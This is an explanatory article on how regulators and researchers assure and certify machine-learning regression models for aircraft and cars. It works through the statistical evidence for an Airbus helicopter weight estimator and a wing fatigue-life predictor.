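The FAA has relied less on general objectives written in advance than on settling new technical questions with each applicant. It has also commissioned research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates existing verification and validation methods and describes uncertainty about how to use and certify machine learning with confidence, which is also the difficulty that EASA's objectives start from.

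### Guidance outside aviation

Lloyd's Register, best known for classifying ships, worked on assuring neural networks in 1996 and 1997, long before these documents were published.

A more recent method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Developers log their decisions during training and check the model on internal test data, which correspond to the validation set in the braking example. Verification then tests the model on data withheld from the development team. The validation curve would belong in the development records, while the verification results would support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements.

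EASA's numbered objectives help reviewers see whether an applicant has left something out, while a safety case helps them see why each piece of evidence is there. If the braking engineers wrote "the estimator is safe on customers' roads" and cited the validation curve as evidence, a reviewer could point out that they hadn't shown why results from the recorded roads should hold on customers' roads.

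Car makers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The icy morning is an ISO 21448 hazard, since the rain sensor and the network both work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole life of a system, from its safety requirements and datasets to monitoring on the road. The car maker must still derive its own error limit from its hazard analysis, as in the calculation that gave 2 in 10,000.

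In the United States, medical device law requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends test data independent of the development data, a statement of statistical uncertainty, and separate results for relevant groups of patients. For the braking network, separate results would mean reporting the 4.8 m error on wet roads alongside the average of 2.1 m.

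US law also allows a manufacturer to agree changes to a device with the FDA in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application each time. For a network, this could mean retraining on new data every year. Each retrained network would have a new validation curve, but it would also have to pass the agreed tests before release. Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service.

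### Do the objectives outrun the methods?

The objectives on generalisation bounds are the main example of what certification guidance asks for besides the validation curve. Christensen and colleagues think statistical theory cannot yet satisfy the new objective on bounds before training for large networks. Their Safety Nets avoid the problem by checking every entry in a complete table, but most regression tasks have no such table.

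If replacing any one training example never changes the network's error on a new example by more than a small amount, the expected generalisation gap cannot exceed that amount. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on how far changing one example can move the weights during training, and reports tighter bounds than existing analytical ones in various settings. It cautions that some other methods rely on approximations to get useful-looking numbers, and so lose the guarantee. Its own bounds are finite only if a boundedness condition holds. This is a promising link between the stability that EASA wants under LM-11 and the bounds it wants under LM-04, but it does not yet give applicants a routine method for large networks.

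In EASA's defence, an objective can be useful before there is a good way to meet it. Researchers and applicants learn from it what evidence is missing, and a better method can later satisfy it without a change to the rules. Until then, applicants can use a test set, and the industry standard limits the consequences by excluding the most critical functions.

A test set can demonstrate moderate failure rates, though not extremely low ones. For large aircraft, safety engineers usually associate major failures with a limit of 1 in 100,000 flight hours. To show that a network meets this limit, the rule of three requires 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred aircraft could record these in 125 days of continuous flying, with the network running in the background and no one acting on its output. Relying on a test set is therefore reasonable for moderate failure rates measured after training, but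 it does not help an applicant who must supply a useful bound for a large network before training begins.

### When compliance becomes paperwork

Several objectives require little more than a description. Applicants describe the network's architecture under LM-01, document the training results under LM-05 and describe the finished model under LM-15. They also propose their own acceptable levels for many measures. The braking engineers could submit every document, choose "MAE below 3 m" as their requirement and meet it with a network that makes dangerous underestimates far too often.

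A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In an official review, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Engineers may be tempted to make a similar assumption about a model after watching its validation curve fall smoothly for 40 epochs.

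EASA partly protects against this by requiring applicants to submit requirements that arise during development to the safety assessment, along with the final test results. If the assessment allows 2 dangerous underestimates in 10,000 emergency stops, reviewers should reject a requirement about the average error. They can do this only if they understand the difference between the two measures and have the authority to reject the requirement.

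EASA asks applicants to keep the collected data, the three datasets and the tools that transformed the data under version control, and to show that they can reproduce the training. An assessor could use these records to check whether any car appears on both sides of the split, a mistake that a published curve would not reveal, and then have the engineers repeat the training with whole cars held out.

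## Two aircraft regression models taken through the process

Two research teams with members from Airbus have each published a regression model with much of the evidence a regulator would want. One model estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off, and the other predicts the fatigue life of an aircraft wing. Most of the evidence for both models comes from checks other than the validation curve.

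### The helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, want to replace the current method of calculating an aircraft's weight, which adds up deliberately pessimistic figures for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate could improve terrain warnings and help engineers decide when to replace parts. The team assumes the estimator needs assurance level C, the highest level in the draft industry standard.

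The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart, so each estimate depends on 350 numbers from 12 seconds of flight. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes these moments one at a time, both forwards and backwards, carrying information from each step to the next. A final layer converts the result into an estimate of the aircraft's weight.

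| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | MAE below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
| Explained variation | R squared above 80% | 84.9% |
| Error in service | Both measures within 5% of their test values, with at least 99% probability | MAE below 2%, R squared above 82.8% |
| Sensitivity to rounding | The smallest possible change in the inputs moves the output by less than 0.001 of its range | Met in two number formats |
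| Internal values | None leaves its specified range | Proved |
| Installed network | Output identical to that of the trained network | Met in eight of nine configurations |

For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 6,000 kg, the 3% limit is 180 kg and the measured MAE is 114 kg. None of the requirements concerns the validation curve. The accuracy claim depends on 2,110 test samples that the team did not use for training.

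### How many take-offs the test needs

The demand for an error within 5% of the test value determines the size of the test set. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the absolute errors, the formula from the braking example becomes

$$n>\left(\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{0.05\,\text{MAE}}\right)^2$$

For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the MAE is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or $0.798s$, and $\sigma$ is $s\sqrt{1-2/\pi}$, or $0.603s$. The ratio of $\sigma$ to the MAE is 0.756 however large the errors are, so the engineers need about 1,500 independent take-offs.

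Valot and colleagues calculate from their measured errors that they need 1,811. However, they give $\sigma$ as 0.05, and with an MAE of 0.019 the formula would require about 18,400. The MAE is a fraction of the maximum take-off weight, but $\sigma$ is probably on the scale of the network's output, which runs from 0 at the operational empty weight to 1 at the maximum take-off weight. The reported upper limit on the MAE supports this explanation, because it is below 2%, whereas a $\sigma$ of 5% of the maximum take-off weight would give a limit of about 2.2%.

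The team obtained that limit by bootstrapping. A program draws 2,110 samples at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates their MAE. After 10,000 repetitions, the spread of the results indicates how much the MAE would vary between test sets of this size. The method works for any error distribution, but it cannot reveal rare large errors that are absent from the test set.

Valot and colleagues compare their limits with 3.15% and 76%, which are the required values loosened by 5%. These thresholds are easier to meet than their own requirement, which sets the margin around the measured value. An MAE of 3.15% in service would be 66% higher than the 1.9% measured in the test. The reported limits still appear to meet the stricter thresholds, which are just under 2% (5% above 1.9%) and 80.7% (5% below 84.9%).

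### What the 99% depends on

The calculation treats the samples as independent. Suppose they come from 100 helicopters, about 21 from each, and the absolute errors of two samples from the same helicopter have a correlation of only 0.01. The 2,110 samples are then equivalent to 1,757 independent ones, fewer than the 1,811 required. With a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to about 1,050. Valot and colleagues do not report how many helicopters the test samples came from.

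The interval also assumes that the test data resemble the data in service. *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Mechouche, Fabre and Valot, 2026) describes the source of its data as Airbus's worldwide fleet in service, which should be more representative than a few test flights. Individual operators can still differ from the fleet. Suppose the MAE is 1.7% on ordinary take-offs and 5.7% when a load hangs from the cargo hook, and hook loads make up 5% of the test set. The overall MAE is then 1.9%, but for an operator who carries hook loads on 40% of take-offs it would be 3.3%, above the limit.

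Cleaning the data can create another difference. A 2024 patent application from Airbus Helicopters, *Method for Training at Least One Artificial Intelligence Model*, includes consistency tests on recorded flight data. If such tests remove recordings with faulty sensors, the measured error does not cover those recordings, and the helicopter needs the same tests on board.

Measuring the error in service is difficult too. Cheung and To (2020), in *Monitoring Gross Weight and Center of Gravity Position*, call the lack of data for verifying such estimators a major challenge, because sensors cannot easily measure weight in flight. If the "true" weights come from loading records, a network trained on them learns any consistent mistake in the records, and the measured error does not include it. For example, if eight passengers each weigh 5 kg more than the records assume, the recorded weight is 40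 kg too low.

### Combinations nobody has flown

Valot and colleagues define the operational design domain by a lowest and a highest value for each parameter. Almost all of this box consists of impossible recordings. Suppose no parameter can change by more than a tenth of its range in half a second. Each value after the first can then lie in at most a fifth of the range, so realistic recordings of one parameter fill at most

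$$0.2^{24}\approx2\times10^{-17}$$

of the possibilities. For all 14 parameters together, the share is at most $0.2^{336}$, or about $10^{-235}$. The test result does not apply to the rest of the box, because the test set contains only real take-offs. But a loose cable could produce readings that jump about wildly while staying within every limit. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certification*, call a box of this kind a "rather loose" criterion.

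The estimator therefore has an out-of-domain check, which marks an estimate as invalid when the inputs break certain rules. A rule can combine parameters, such as rejecting inputs where one is low and another is high. The team may also exclude regions with little data or where the network does badly. If the team chooses these regions by looking at test errors, it needs new test data.

Rules cannot cover every strange recording, so the system design also includes a detector for unusual data, which the team leaves to future work. Mechouche and colleagues propose monitoring the domain with functional principal component analysis. This method describes each recording as the average recording plus different amounts of a few typical patterns, so engineers can set limits on a small set of numbers instead of 350. Erratic jumps that match none of the patterns would barely change these numbers, so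 the monitor should also measure how much of the recording the patterns do not reproduce.

### Proofs and tests for the flight computer

A standard LSTM with the team's original design has no upper limit on some internal values, which could overflow on a flight computer. Valot and colleagues replaced the unlimited parts with clamps, which raise values below 0 to 0 and lower values above 1 to 1. The memory after step $t$ is

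$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t$$

where $f_t$ is the share of the old memory that the network keeps, $\tilde c_t$ the new information and $i_t$ the share of it that the network adds. With clamps, all three lie between 0 and 1. The memory starts at 0 and grows by at most 1 per step, so after 25 steps it cannot exceed 25. Interval bound propagation automates this reasoning by calculating the possible range of each layer from the range of the layer before. The resulting proof covers the whole box, including recordings that nobody has flown, but it concerns only the size of the numbers and not the accuracy of the estimate.

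The final clamp also prevents the estimator from detecting an overloaded helicopter, because it keeps the estimate between the operational empty weight and the maximum take-off weight. If a helicopter with a limit of 6,000 kg takes off at 6,400 kg, the estimate will be at least 400 kg too low. The rules forbid such a take-off, but a pilot who has made a loading mistake would need a warning.

The evidence on rounding is weaker than the requirement, which applies to every possible input. The team tested samples of inputs and used bootstrapping to calculate a 99% limit.

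The team checked the installed network by running it on two processors with different compilers and number formats. In eight of nine configurations, its output was identical to the trained network's on every test sample, so the measured MAE applies exactly to the installed network. The output differed in the ninth, which used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. When the team switched the same compiler to strict arithmetic, the outputs matched.

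### The fatigue-life predictor

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* predicts how many flights a point on a tactical aircraft's wing will last before a detectable crack forms. Engineers normally calculate this with lengthy simulations of airflow and stress. The researchers trained their model on the results for 38 wing locations, seven missions and four stress concentration factors, which measure how much a hole or notch amplifies the local stress.

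A single network learned the whole calculation poorly, so they divided it into three stages:

1. Predict the stresses at each location from flight parameters. The mean errors were 0.04% on the ground and 0.5 to 1.2% in flight.
2. Predict the damage from these stresses. One network handles the large change in stress between ground and flight, and another handles gusts and manoeuvres. Their mean errors were 8.1 and 9.5%.
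3. Add the two kinds of damage, $D_1$ and $D_2$, after $n$ flights, and calculate the life as $N=n/(D_1+D_2)$. This is Miner's rule, under which a part fails when its damage reaches 1.

For example, if 1,000 flights cause damage of 0.020 and 0.005, the predicted life is 40,000 flights.

The study includes training and validation curves for all three networks. Each pair falls and stays close together, although the curves for gust damage are noisier. Lacasa and colleagues, whose validation method the study follows, suggest choosing the number of epochs from the lowest test error, which would use up the test set. The fatigue researchers avoided this by keeping a separate validation set for tuning. Their test errors for fatigue life vary far more than the smooth curves would suggest:

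| Relative error | All test cases | Lives of 1,000 to 1 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.60% | 2.88% |
| Mean | 11.37% | 3.99% |
| Largest | 424.89% | 17.65% |

An error above 100% can only be an overestimate, so the worst prediction was more than five times the correct life. The researchers consider such errors harmless because they occur at lives of over a million flights, far more than any aircraft will make. This is reasonable as long as the large errors stay in that range.

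### Checks on the data split

Lacasa and colleagues developed their ten-step method with Airbus. They demonstrate it on a network that predicts how close a fuselage is to six kinds of structural failure. Before judging the errors, they check whether the training and test sets are suitable.

They first group the cases by categorical inputs, such as position on the fuselage. No more than 5% of the test cases may belong to groups without training cases, and a chi-squared test compares the group proportions in the training and test sets. They then measure the distance from each test case to its nearest training case and compare it with the distances between neighbouring training cases. A distance below the 2.5th percentile of these suggests a near-copy, and a distance above the 97.5th percentile suggests an isolated case. The split passes if at least 95% of the test cases fall between these limits.

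The fatigue data failed two such checks. The number of flights and the flight time had different distributions in the training and test sets (p = 0.001). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one of every 1,000 splits. The distance check flagged three of the 121 test cases as near-copies and eight as isolated, leaving 90.9% valid. The study still calls the split adequate, noting that the two variables cover similar ranges in both sets.

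The failed distance check is less serious than it looks, because the pass mark is too strict for a small test set. Even if both sets come from the same distribution, about 5% of cases will fall outside the two percentiles. With 121 independent cases, a perfect split would fail about 40% of the time and have 11 or more flagged cases about 4% of the time. Leaving out the 11 flagged cases would raise the mean error only from 11.4% to 11.7%. The check also did not flag the worst prediction, which had an error of 425%. The mean error was 10.2% for the isolated cases and 0.8% for the near-copies, too low for either group to have included that prediction.

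A greater weakness is that the split does not test the model on new missions. For each wing location, the researchers randomly chose five missions for training, one for validation and one for testing. On average, each mission is in the training data for 27 of the 38 locations. The test shows that the model can predict missing combinations of known missions and locations, but an operator planning an eighth mission needs evidence that it works on new missions.

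Some of mission A's altitudes and weights are unlike those of the other missions, and its error for steady-flight stress was 1.12%, compared with 0.60 to 0.79% for the others. The network had trained on mission A at other locations, so the error on a mission it had not trained on could be larger. The researchers could measure this error by withholding each mission from all 38 locations in turn.

### Finding where the errors are

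In the fuselage example, R squared was 0.999 on about a million test cases, but Lacasa and colleagues still examined the whole distribution of signed errors. A bell curve did not fit, and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted only the small errors. Both predicted fewer extreme errors than actually occurred, and some of the actual extreme errors were dangerous overestimates of the safety margin.

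The next step is to find which inputs are associated with large errors. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the mean error differs between groups of cases, and Levene's test does the same for the spread. Both the mean and the spread differed between the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the fuselage, and four stringers had much more variable errors than the rest. Grouping can also reveal nonlinear patterns. For one load, the error had no significant linear trend ($p=0.59$), but its mean differed between ranges of the load ($p=0.01$).

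With 26 inputs, there are about 67 million combinations, too many for engineers to examine this way. Lacasa and colleagues suggest using expert advice or permutation importance, in which engineers shuffle one input's values among the test cases and measure how much the error grows. If shuffling the rain readings barely affected the braking network's error on wet roads, the network's output would depend little on the rain sensor.

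Engineers also group errors by the size of the output, because accuracy matters most near failure. In the fatigue study, the relative error in the main kind of damage tended to fall as the damage rose, with a rank correlation of −0.35. The predictor is therefore more accurate for short lives, where mistakes are dangerous. The researchers partly attribute this to their loss function, the mean absolute error (MAE), which they say penalises errors at high damage more. But they trained the networks on the logarithm of the damage, so the MAE penalises the same relative error equally at any damage level. A 10% overestimate, for example, adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm whether the damage is 0.1 or 0.001. The pattern probably has another cause, and engineers should not rely on the loss function to preserve it after retraining.

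### From errors to a prediction interval

The final step uses the validation errors to put an interval around each prediction. For lives between 1,000 and 1 million flights, the fatigue researchers found that about 95% of the validation errors were below 13.5%, so a predicted life of 100,000 flights becomes an interval from 86,500 to 113,500. Such intervals contained the correct value in 80 of 84 test cases (95.24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88 to 99%). The researchers had also used the validation set for tuning, which could have made the intervals too narrow, but the test shows no sign of this.

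A 95% interval gives modest protection for a wing with 38 critical locations. If the misses were independent, the chance that all 38 intervals contain the correct value would be $0.95^{38}$, or 14%. Fatigue engineers also divide the calculated life by a scatter factor to allow for variation in the material. With a factor of 3, they would limit the part to about 33,000 flights, and a 13.5% error would use up only a small part of the margin. They would still have to show that the remaining margin covers the variation in the material.

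Lacasa and colleagues also calculate separate intervals for each input and for the output. The overlap of all these intervals is the least cautious choice, though they describe it as the most conservative. For example, the overlap of 90 to 110 and 95 to 120 is 95 to 110, which is narrower than either. With 26 inputs there are 28 intervals, and each could miss a different 5% of cases. A cautious engineer would use a range wide enough to include all 28 intervals.

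### What the two cases establish

| | Helicopter weight | Fatigue life |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 2,110 samples of take-offs | 121 combinations of location, mission and stress factor |
| What the test supports | A low average error on similar take-offs | Close agreement with the usual calculation for known missions, except at very long lives |
| Assumption about the future | Loads, operators and sensors stay as they were in the test data | The aircraft flies the same missions under similar conditions |
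| Main gaps | Rare large errors, unusual recordings, overloaded helicopters | New missions, comparison with real cracks |

The fatigue test compares the network's output with a calculation, so it cannot reveal errors in that calculation. Such errors could come from Miner's rule, which ignores how one load can change the damage done by the next. The weight estimator is trained on data from real flights, which avoids this problem only if the recorded weights are right.

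Neither team limits how often a dangerous error may occur. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, proposes the exceedance rate, which is how often the error exceeds a set limit, as a safety measure for regression. For the weight estimator, a requirement could allow an underestimate of more than 5% of the maximum take-off weight on at most one take-off in 1,000. If the estimator's errors are normally distributed around zero, an MAE of 1.9% implies about 18 such underestimates in 1,000 take-offs. The estimator would then fail this requirement, even though it would comfortably pass its present accuracy requirement. Even without a single such error, 2,110 independent test samples could only show a rate below 1.4 in 1,000, which is not enough to show that the requirement is met.

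Engineers have time to check a fatigue prediction before the aircraft flies, unlike a pilot using the weight estimate during take-off. The fatigue researchers present their model as a complement to the usual simulations, and it could help engineers choose which locations to simulate. If every relative error stays within the 17.65% found in the test, the predicted life of the weakest location is at most $1.1765/0.8235=1.43$ times the shortest predicted life. Engineers could then run the full calculation only for locations whose predicted lives are no more than 43% longer than the shortest.
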